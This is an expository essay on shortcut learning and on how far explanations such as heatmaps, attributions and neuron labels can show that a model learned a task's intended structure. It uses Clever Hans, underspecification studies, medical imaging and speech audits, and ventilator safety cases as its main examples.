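# Whether explanations can show that a model has learned the intended structure of a task and not a shortcut

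## Shortcuts and the limits of held-out accuracy

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a model's training and test data but is not the rule the task calls for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that classifies cows correctly on their usual grassland but fails when they appear elsewhere, because it relies on the grass. The task calls for a rule about the animal's shape, its parts and how they fit together. A task's intended structure consists of concepts like these, and the relations among them, that a model should use to solve the task.

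The usual check on a trained model is held-out accuracy. Developers split their data at random, train the model on one part, and measure the share of correct answers on the other. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split puts the same coincidences in both parts. If the cows stand on grass in the training pictures, they stand on grass in the test pictures too. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) collects cases from medicine to finance, including X-ray classifiers that rely on traces of the hospital or scanner and skin-lesion classifiers that rely on the ruler in the photograph. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) grades evaluation methods on a scale that runs up to 5. A random split scores 2, and a score of 3 requires data from another period, region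 or device.

People who want to know what a model has learned often turn to explanations. In this field, an explanation is any output offered as an account of why a model answered as it did. A sensible-looking account can lead people to conclude that the model has learned the intended structure. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what shortcuts look like from outside, which a famous case from before computers illustrates.

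### A horse and a horse classifier

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission of thirteen investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then asked Hans questions whose answers no one present knew. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse read number cards correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the totals.

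Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. This suggested that the cue was visual, and it turned out to be the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort had the same result.

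Von Osten's exhibitions were a kind of held-out test, in which his horse answered new questions, mostly correctly. But nearly all of them included a questioner who knew the answer, so they could not show whether the horse was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner.

A century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the same fault in an image classifier that recognised horses. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses many small image patches into summary statistics and applies a linear rule to them. In the supplement, they report each system's average precision on the class "horse", a score that is high when the system ranks pictures with horses above pictures without.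 The older classifier scored 80.45% and the network scored 81.60%, with no statistically significant difference.

The researchers then drew heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest over a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag, and the benchmark's users had overlooked it. In 2026, researchers reopened the question of what heatmaps over watermarks can prove, but in this case there was other evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected one. Pfungst used the same method in his test with the fourteen taps, changing only the cue and checking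 whether the answer changed.

### Many models with the same score

Such cases may occur even when the training data is good. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally strong held-out performance. If developers select on that performance alone, which of these models they get is arbitrary. Training may therefore return a model that doesn't follow the intended rule, even if another candidate does.

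A shortcut can also score better than the intended rule. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion that worries them, and their judgement may rest on things that the photograph does not show. If so, a model that ignores the ink will be less accurate on the test. Under underspecification, by contrast, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, but selecting models by score does not favour it.

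To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A classifier's rank on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

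The group found the same with language when it trained models to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. The models' test scores were all between 96.0% and 96.5%. The group then gave them sentences whose wording settles the answer, but where a model could also rely on stereotypes about who does which job. It measured the correlation between each model's preferences and the real share of women in each occupation. This ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another, a difference that could not be seen in the test scores.

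In a simple epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. D'Amour and colleagues show two such pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

### A classifier with one free number

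The same thing can happen in a classifier small enough to write on one line. Suppose it has to tell two digits apart in coloured pictures. Let the shape s be +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, and let the hue h be +1 for red and −1 for green. The task calls for a decision by shape. In the training pictures, however, shape and hue always agree, so that s = h. The classifier computes

score = a·s + (1 − a)·h

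where a is a number between 0 and 1. It names the first digit if the score is positive and the second if it is negative.

Since h equals s throughout the training data, the score there is a·s + (1 − a)·s, which equals s whatever the value of a. Held-out pictures from the same source also have s = h, so every value of a gives 100% accuracy on them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a number according to how much the score would change with it. For a, that amount is s − h, which is zero on every training picture, so a keeps its starting value. More pictures of the same kind would make no difference, and a theorem extends the point to any amount of observed data.

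If the classifier sees the second digit in red, then s = −1 and h = +1, so the score is 1 − 2a. With a = 0.9 the score is −0.8 and the answer is right. With a = 0.2 it is +0.6 and the answer is wrong. When shape and hue disagree, the classifier answers by shape if a is above 0.5 and by hue if a is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the score is zero and there is no answer. Recolouring the test pictures at random would mismatch shape and hue in half of them, and the accuracy of the classifier with a = 0.2 would fall from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing.

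Geirhos and colleagues ran much the same experiment with a real network. They trained it to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules work on both the training data and the matching test data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned to use location, and it did no better than chance once the researchers moved the objects. They add that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". People would say the task is about shape, but the pictures are equally compatible with a task about location.

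The one-line classifier example understates the problem in one respect, because real networks are biased towards some cues and the classifier is not. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a bias towards simplicity, in which networks tend to use whichever predictive cue is easiest to fit, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark. Hue is usually easier to fit than shape.

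### Diagnoses from silence

Speech datasets that many groups use to train models to detect illness can contain strong shortcuts. In one such dataset, earlier work had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches alone. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined five more datasets to see whether that result was unusual. From each recording, they took the full audio, the first second only, and the stretches in which a speech detector found no speech, joined end to end. They trained the same simple type of classifier on each version and tested it on speakers who were not in its training data. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. They come from the runs that used wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, to convert the sound into numbers.

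| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

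In TORGO, the classifier did slightly better without the speech than with it. For depression, the speech did not improve its performance. In about 85% of the recordings in these two collections, the participant does not speak during the first second, so that second is hardly more informative than silence. UCLASS includes only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. Jouaiti and Ma instead used it to test whether the sound reveals where a recording was made, and found that it does. In MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the score dropped from 0.74 to 0.46 without speech, roughly as one would expect if the classifier needed the voice.

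If a classifier succeeds on silence, the data contain a shortcut, but a classifier given the full recording may not use it. Jouaiti and Ma say that they have not traced the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them. TORGO also has only fifteen speakers, about three of whom end up in the test set. And the silent segments may contain some clinical information, since pauses or breaths might reflect illness. Still, a high score on the full recordings of TORGO or DAIC-WOZ is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about speech.

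### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation might establish what a model relies on if held-out accuracy cannot. There are several kinds of explanation, and they show quite different things.

Feature attribution rates how important each part of the input is to the answer, and is often shown as a heatmap. For the shape-and-hue classifier, the natural attribution is a·s for shape and (1 − a)·h for hue, which add up to the classifier's score.

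A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that would have flipped the answer. With a = 0.2, recolouring the digit is enough.

Concept-based explanations measure how sensitive the model's answer is to ideas that people have named, such as "striped" or "has a wheel". Mechanistic explanations describe the parts inside the network and what each contributes to the computation. Verbal explanations are now often written by the same language model that gave the answer.

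All of these can go wrong in the same way, and the standard terms for describing it come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and is then used to explain a separate model's decisions. Its output will sound right because it has learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties that output to the decisions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the concern to language models that explain themselves, and argues that current training and evaluation favour plausibility.

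Von Osten also had a plausible explanation, which was that Hans could hear questions the questioner spoke only inwardly. Horses have keen hearing, and his experiments seemed to support him. With the horse's hearing supposedly blocked, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and with it free, all 28 were right, as he had predicted. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the ears blocked, and equally good ones when he did not ask the question even inwardly. The explanation was unfaithful to what the horse was doing. Pfungst thought von Osten's own trials had failed to show this because von Osten's expectations had shaped the results.

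The heatmap over the copyright tag is the reverse case. It was useful because it correctly showed how that classifier recognised horses, even though a copyright tag is an absurd way to recognise one.

In the speech audit, Jouaiti and Ma computed Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, for TORGO using a smaller set of hand-designed sound features. Loudness ranked highest, which is suspicious because it depends on the microphone and the recording level. They equalised the loudness of the recordings and repeated the analysis. The top features now included the variability of a vocal-tract resonance during voiced speech, which is much closer to what a clinician might hope for. Yet a classifier could still reach 0.92 on the silent stretches. The explanation had become more plausible, but the shortcut was as available as before, and the attribution alone could not show whether the model was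 free of shortcuts.

An explanation therefore has to face a check that it could fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the one-line classifier shows why that is sensible. When a = 0.6, the explanation "it decides by shape" matches the classifier's answer on every possible picture. But the first digit scores 1 in red and only 0.2 in green, so hue still accounts for much of the classifier's margin. When a = 0.2, the same explanation is false, though it fits every answer in the training data.

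## The argument from explanation to intended structure

People who look at a sensible heatmap and conclude that a model has learned its task as intended are making an argument, though they seldom write it out. It needs four premises:

1. Statement: someone has stated the intended structure in terms that an explanation could contradict.
2. Dependence: the explanation depends on what the model relies on.
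3. Discrimination: on the inputs examined, a model using a shortcut would yield a different explanation.
4. Transfer: what holds on those inputs also holds on the inputs that matter later.

Given these premises, an explanation that fits the stated structure is a reason to expect the model to use that structure in the cases that matter. The same heatmap is very weak evidence if any one of the premises is false. The coloured digits show how each premise can fail.

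A statement of the intended structure should be specific enough for an explanation to contradict it. "The network decides by the digit's shape, whatever its colour" is specific enough, because an explanation that gave weight to colour would count against it. "The network understands digits" is too vague for any heatmap to contradict. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) includes such a statement in its definition of an explanation, which has three parts: a part of the model, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. A heatmap alone contains no hypothesis, though it can be evidence for one.

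Dependence fails if the explanation would have been the same whatever the model relied on, as with the text generator that only imitates human explanations.

Discrimination is a stricter demand than dependence. In a coloured digit, the shape and the hue occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap will highlight the digit whether the model decides by shape or by hue. The heatmap depends on the model, and would look different if the model used the background, but it cannot separate these two rules. Researchers can check dependence without knowing what the shortcut might be, for example by scrambling the model and seeing whether the heatmap changes, but to check discrimination they need a particular rival rule in mind.

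Transfer fails if, for example, the network uses shape in bright pictures and color in dim ones, but the people inspecting it looked only at bright ones.

### What an explanation adds to accuracy

Held-out accuracy could not distinguish a = 0.9 from a = 0.2 in the one-line classifier. It is not obvious how an explanation could do better, since people usually compute explanations on the same pictures.

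Gradient times input, a common attribution method, multiplies each input's value by the rate at which the score changes when that input alone changes. The score is a·s + (1 − a)·h, so the rate is a for shape and 1 − a for hue. For the first digit in red, s and h are both 1, so the attributions are a and 1 − a. Shape gets 0.9 and hue gets 0.1 when a = 0.9, and shape gets 0.2 and hue gets 0.8 when a = 0.2, although both classifiers give this picture a score of 1.

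The extra information comes from changing one input alone. Shape and hue always change together in the data, so the data don't reveal the value of a. To find the rate for shape, the method changes shape while keeping hue fixed. No two training or test pictures differ in this way, so the explanation tests behaviour that the data don't cover. Anyone could get the same number without an attribution method by showing the classifier the second digit in red and solving for a from the score, 1 − 2a.

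Explanations can therefore add to what accuracy shows only if they draw on something beyond the model's answers to the matched pictures, such as its response to altered inputs or its internal weights. This is easy with the one-line classifier, because its inputs are already separated into shape and hue and its score is a straight-line function, so the rates are the same on every picture. A real network receives pixels that carry shape and hue together, and its rates vary from picture to picture.

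### Verifying, corroborating and raising a probability

Working out *a* verifies the claim about the one-line classifier beyond doubt. A heatmap of a large network does not provide that certainty, so the support it gives must be weaker.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that no number of white swans can verify the law that all swans are white, but a single black swan can refute it. He called a theory corroborated if it had passed severe tests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he denied that corroboration gives any evidence that a theory is true.

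In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, Rubin (2025) compares Popper's idea of a severe test with that of Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. Popper wanted crucial tests, in which a serious rival hypothesis predicts a different result. Pfungst's test with the fourteen taps was crucial in this sense, because a horse that could add 3 and 4 would have stopped at seven. For Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. That probability depends on the whole testing procedure, including unreported attempts.

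Mayo's version suits explanations well. A heatmap that shows no sign of a shortcut corroborates the claim that the model learned the intended structure if a model with a shortcut would probably have produced a heatmap that revealed it. This condition is a probabilistic form of the discrimination premise.

Bayes' rule turns this into a degree of belief:

P(intended | heatmap) = P(intended) × P(heatmap | intended) / P(heatmap)

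Suppose that, before seeing the heatmap, an inspector gives the intended rule and a shortcut a probability of 0.5 each. A reassuring heatmap appears with probability 0.9 under the intended rule and 0.8 under the shortcut, as might happen with the coloured digits. The probability that the model learned the intended rule and produces a reassuring heatmap is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the corresponding probability for the shortcut is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Seeing a reassuring heatmap therefore raises the probability of the intended rule only from 0.5 to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53.

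If a model with the shortcut would produce a reassuring heatmap with probability only 0.1, the share is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. The heatmap could look the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't reveal this probability. Experimenters can estimate it by training models on data with a planted shortcut and counting how often their heatmaps are reassuring.

Popper also proposed a measure of severity, the probability of the evidence given the theory and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the inspector's prior stands in for background knowledge, this is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. It is 1.06 for the weak test above and 1.8 for the strong one. But passing a severe test does not guarantee that a theory is probable. If the inspector had given the intended rule a prior of 0.1, perhaps because the shortcut is much easier to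 fit, the strong test would score 5 on Popper's measure but raise the rule's probability only to 0.5.

Additional heatmaps of one model on similar pictures provide less evidence than independent ones would, because whatever hides the shortcut in one picture tends to hide it in the next. Nineteen reassuring heatmaps from the weak test would together outweigh a single one from the strong test, but only if each were independent of the others given the model's rule.

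Choosing among explanation methods weakens the evidence further. Suppose an inspector tries five methods and shows only the most reassuring result. If a model with the shortcut has a 0.1 chance of passing each, and the results are independent, it has a 0.41 chance of passing at least one. A model with the intended rule is almost certain to pass at least one, so the probability that a model that passes has learned the intended rule is 0.71 instead of 0.90. Rubin points out that Mayo's account penalises this sort of selection and Popper's measure does not, because Popper's depends only on the logical relation between the evidence and the theory.

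### Is refuting easier than confirming?

The calculation for an alarming heatmap is the same, except that each probability is subtracted from 1. The last two rows of the table add two more invented tests. In all four cases, the intended rule starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Chance of a reassuring heatmap under the intended rule | Chance under the shortcut | Intended rule after a reassuring heatmap | Intended rule after an alarming heatmap |
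|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, clean and alarming heatmaps are equally strong evidence. In the 0.99 row, a sound model hardly ever produces an alarming heatmap, so an alarming one is close to decisive and a clean one is nearly worthless as evidence. In the bottom row, the method often produces alarming heatmaps even for sound models, so an alarming one proves little and a clean one is strong evidence. Refuting the claim that a model is sound is therefore easier than confirming it only if the method rarely raises false alarms.

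A heatmap alone cannot refute the claim "The model decides by shape, whatever the colour". The claim covers every input, so one input on which colour changes the answer would refute it, just as one black swan refutes "All swans are white". Popper's swan example suggests that refuting such a claim should always be easier than confirming it. But a heatmap bears on the claim only with further assumptions, above all that the method is faithful, and an inspector who dislikes the result can blame those assumptions instead. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that conclusive falsification is just as hard as conclusive verification.

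Popper accepted that scientists may rescue a theory by revising an assumption, provided that the revision yields new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that there was another planet. They worked out where it had to be and found Neptune. An inspector who dismisses an alarming heatmap as a fault of the method can also derive a prediction and test it. If the copyright tag in the horse pictures had lit up by accident, erasing it would have left the model's answer unchanged, but the answer changed.

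In practice, refuting the claim that a model has learned the intended structure does have one advantage over confirming it. An alarming explanation points to a particular cue, which someone can test by erasing it or pasting it elsewhere. A reassuring explanation has to count against every shortcut the model might be using, including those nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how likely it is that one of these would also look fine. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) describes heatmaps in this negative role. They can expose and rule out a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

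### A neuron for "doctor" or "male"

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations could themselves become a form of testing if they met the standards of other scientific claims. An explanation should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and when the inputs vary. It should also make definite predictions about what the model will do in untested conditions.

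Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender here, and the model writes the masculine *el doctor* although the English sentence gives none. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers who find a neuron that causes the masculine article. On the training data, the neuron is active exactly when the sentence is about a doctor, and so exactly when it is about a man. The neuron could therefore be labeled "doctor" or "male". If "doctor" is right, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if "male" is right, the neuron only passes on the person's gender and its role implies no bias.

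In this example, the neuron does cause the masculine article, so an explanation that cites it is faithful up to that point. Switching the neuron off would remove the article whether the neuron means "doctor" or "male", so this test can't distinguish the two readings. Repeating the study on similar sentences can't either. Lee and colleagues conclude that both readings are reproducible and that only their different predictions outside the training data can distinguish them. One such test is a sentence in which the doctor is clearly a woman, where the neuron should be active if it means "doctor" and inactive if it means "male".

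This is the same problem as in the one-line classifier, with profession and gender in place of shape and hue, except that the ambiguity is now in how we label a part of the model rather than in the model's answers. Even when we look inside a model, we still need inputs on which the intended rule and the shortcut disagree.

Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each word, meet none of them. Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts labelled by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Probing trains a small classifier to read a concept from a model's internal state. It is reproducible and gets a "maybe" on the other two standards. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the internal state as a short list of active features, are not reproducible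 and also get a "maybe" on the other two.

These grades are the judgements of a position paper, but a specific case supports the complaint about sparse autoencoders. Earlier researchers had used chat transcripts to find a feature for refusing requests, and the feature did not transfer to ordinary web text in the same model. Someone who had tested it only on chats would have wrongly expected it to transfer.

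### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a model to predict some phenomenon, explain the model, and read the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this last step fails however reliable the model and faithful the explanation. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

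They support this with three cases. In the first, networks trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays did well on held-out images. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, which radiographers put on an image to show left and right. Researchers confirmed this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps were faithful, but they displayed the markers in the same way as the signs of disease. Researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists examine to see that the markers were spurious.

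In the second case, the misleading cue is how patients lie or stand for the X-ray, and it goes with the diagnosis in every population researchers can test. A model that relies on signs of disease and a model that relies on posture then make the same predictions in all these populations, so validation results can't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient positioned as healthy patients usually are could distinguish them, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to produce the image deliberately or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either approach requires them to already know something about the phenomenon.

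The third case removes the misleading cue. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but one uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon and the other uses different steps. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who infers the structure of the phenomenon from the second model will believe something false, while a colleague who infers it from the first will believe something true. Since the model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness support both beliefs equally well, they cannot be what justifies the true one.

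Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can still suggest how the phenomenon might work if theory or further experiments support it. Sullivan, whose work they build on, calls the lack of such support "link uncertainty", meaning a lack of evidence that connects a model to its target. She compares three equally opaque deep networks. One of them, a melanoma classifier, has little link uncertainty because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.

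There is more uncertainty about the "deep patient" model, which was trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict illnesses. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for the disease at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing carries little information. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to run tests. The uncertainty is greatest for a network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although many of the features it used were grooming habits and photographic conventions.

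Sullivan is more hopeful than Oh and Jin about what we can learn from opaque models, but they agree that the decisive evidence comes from outside the model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about language models that predict people's choices. Even a faithful account of the model's computation, which is hard to get, would not show how the people decided.

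### When the intended structure is already known

Unlike these scientists, a developer who checks a digit classifier has nothing to discover about digits, because people have already decided that the shape should determine the answer. The developer wants to know whether the model follows that rule, which is a question about the model. Oh and Jin object that the right structure has to come from somewhere other than the model and its explanation, and here it comes from the rule people set.

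Their third case then has a different result. The two perfect models tie on reliability and faithfulness, but one explanation describes the intended steps and the other describes different steps. A developer who has written down the intended steps can compare each explanation with them, whereas a scientist who does not know which steps are right has no way to choose between the two. The main objection therefore does not apply to a check against a known structure. However, such a check depends more on faithfulness, and some of Oh and Jin's other points still raise problems.

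One problem is that the argument can be circular. People often judge an explanation method by whether its highlights match expert annotations. Oh and Jin point out that such a match supports the method only if the model already relies on the features it should. A developer who trusts the heatmaps because they match the annotations, and then concludes from the same match that the model is sound, has assumed the conclusion. Showing that the model depends on the intended structure requires separate evidence.

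The posture case also remains a problem. Radiologists know that a diagnosis should depend on disease and not on posture. But that knowledge helps only if the explanation would look different for a model that relies on disease than for one that relies on posture, and a bright patch over the chest may be consistent with both.

Another question is how finely anyone has specified the structure. Developers can build some of it into a model. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, discuss a system by the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. One turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the other turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic without interpreting either network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026)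 gives such constraints a larger role, proposing that design choices taken from theory are what allow a deep network to represent its target.

Oh and Jin accept that such a constraint works for the steps it specifies. A model that must go through the right steps cannot use posture in place of disease at those steps. Within each step, however, it can do anything that fits the data. The network that draws the tissue map might still use some trace of the scanner to decide where one tissue ends, and the two-step design would not prevent this. Whether this matters depends on the task. If the tissue map has to be right on scans from new machines, the developer also needs a specification for the map.

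### Explanations in safety cases

In medicine, people know only part of the intended structure but still have to decide whether to use the model. Safety engineers make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. They often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Explanations already appear in these trees, so readers can see how much of the argument depends on them.

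Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to come off it within the hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and waiting too long exposes the patient to pneumonia. The group used a public collection of intensive-care records. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, which people can read directly, scored 0.827. The group chose the network over logistic regression and explained it afterwards.

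They did this with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and averaged the results over the dataset. The most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation or agitation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and it agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

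In the tree, this ranking supports the claim that the network has learned a valid clinical association. Two smaller claims link the ranking to that claim, one that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice and the other that clinical evidence supports the ranking. The claim of valid association, along with claims about robustness, accuracy, data and software, helps support the top claim, that the network meets its safety requirement.

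The four premises are not equally well supported here. The checklist predates the network, so it is an independent statement of at least some of the intended structure, although nobody had listed the rankings that would have counted against the network. The dependence premise rests on general arguments for DeepLIFT. Jia and colleagues themselves warn that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and that different evaluations favour different methods.

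The argument is weakest on discrimination. Clinicians directly control the ventilator's mode, and some modes are unsuitable for patients who are starting to breathe for themselves. A network might therefore have learned to detect that staff were already preparing to remove the tube, much as the deep patient model seems to have picked up doctors' decisions to run tests. Its ranking could look very similar to that of a network that had learned the intended structure.

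Jia and colleagues also give three counterfactual explanations for one patient, each an altered record that flips the prediction from staying on the ventilator to coming off it. All three change the ventilator's mode, halve one of its pressure settings and add a successful trial of breathing without support. The group presents them as evidence of robustness because at least five entries have to change, but says that one patient is not enough to establish it. However, the shared changes are largely things that staff do when they think a patient is nearly ready to come off the ventilator. This does not prove that the network uses a shortcut, because staff also change the settings in response to real improvement. The explanations fit either reading, so they are closer to the test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 than to the one with 0.9 and 0.1.

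The safety case does not rely too heavily on explanations. Jia and colleagues call them valuable but insufficient, say that clinical trials will often be needed, and had not deployed the network. They accept that an explanation only describes a model, and leave clinicians to judge whether what it describes is acceptable. Ward and Habli add that even faithful explanations can mislead. Several very different explanations may fit a model equally well, and a small change to the input can produce a different explanation.

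A more informative test of the ventilator network would use cases in which the cues conflict, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* suggests. These would include patients who were fit to breathe alone before the staff had changed the settings, and patients whose settings the staff had changed too soon. A network that relies on the patient's condition would give different answers in these cases from one that relies on the staff's actions.

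## Stating the intended structure in advance

In the ventilator case, clinicians found the network's ranking of inputs sensible, but nobody had written down beforehand which rankings would count against the network. People who read an explanation before deciding how to judge it are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The heatmaps highlight fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition, and may conclude that the model has learned to detect it. But the heatmap is only a grid of numbers, and the clinician supplied the concept "fatty liver".

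The risk is greatest with images. Each input in a table of patient records already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, but a single pixel does not. Someone has to decide what a bright patch stands for, and they can easily settle on what they hoped to see.

### From an impression to a hypothesis

Cinà and colleagues propose a procedure called semantic match, in which people write down their interpretation as a hypothesis and measure how well the explanations fit it. The hypothesis has the form "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it covers and B describes the explanation expected in them. For a model that sorts road pictures into safe and dangerous, A might be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B might be "at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box around the crossing".

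The simplest score is the share of A cases in which B holds, but it counts an explanation with 79% on the crossing as a failure and one with 80% as a success. Cinà and colleagues instead define a distance between explanations, such as the difference between their percentages on the crossing, and pick a reference explanation that satisfies the hypothesis. The median distance from the reference to the other explanations measures how consistent they are. A second score, the AUC, measures how well the distance separates explanations that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

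In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of four to nine coloured squares and rectangles, exactly one of them red. The network had to classify the red shape as big or small for its picture, which depends on its own size and on the sizes of the largest and smallest shapes. It was right on 91.5% of the test pictures. The researchers then computed Shapley values for every pixel and tested hypotheses about how much of the attribution was on the red shape, such as "at least 10%" and "less than 5%". The AUC was high throughout, as expected, because the hypothesis and the distance both use this percentage. The median distance was more informative. It was typically about 6 percentage points, even when the reference had less than 5% on the red shape, so most explanations put little of their attribution on that shape.

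The researchers then added the largest and smallest shapes to the hypothesis. The three shapes together generally received less than half of the attribution, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations. The scores do not establish this, because a network that compared the red shape with every other shape would also spread its attribution widely and would usually give the right answer. The measure also adds up the absolute attribution of every background pixel, so a little noise in each could lower the shapes' share.

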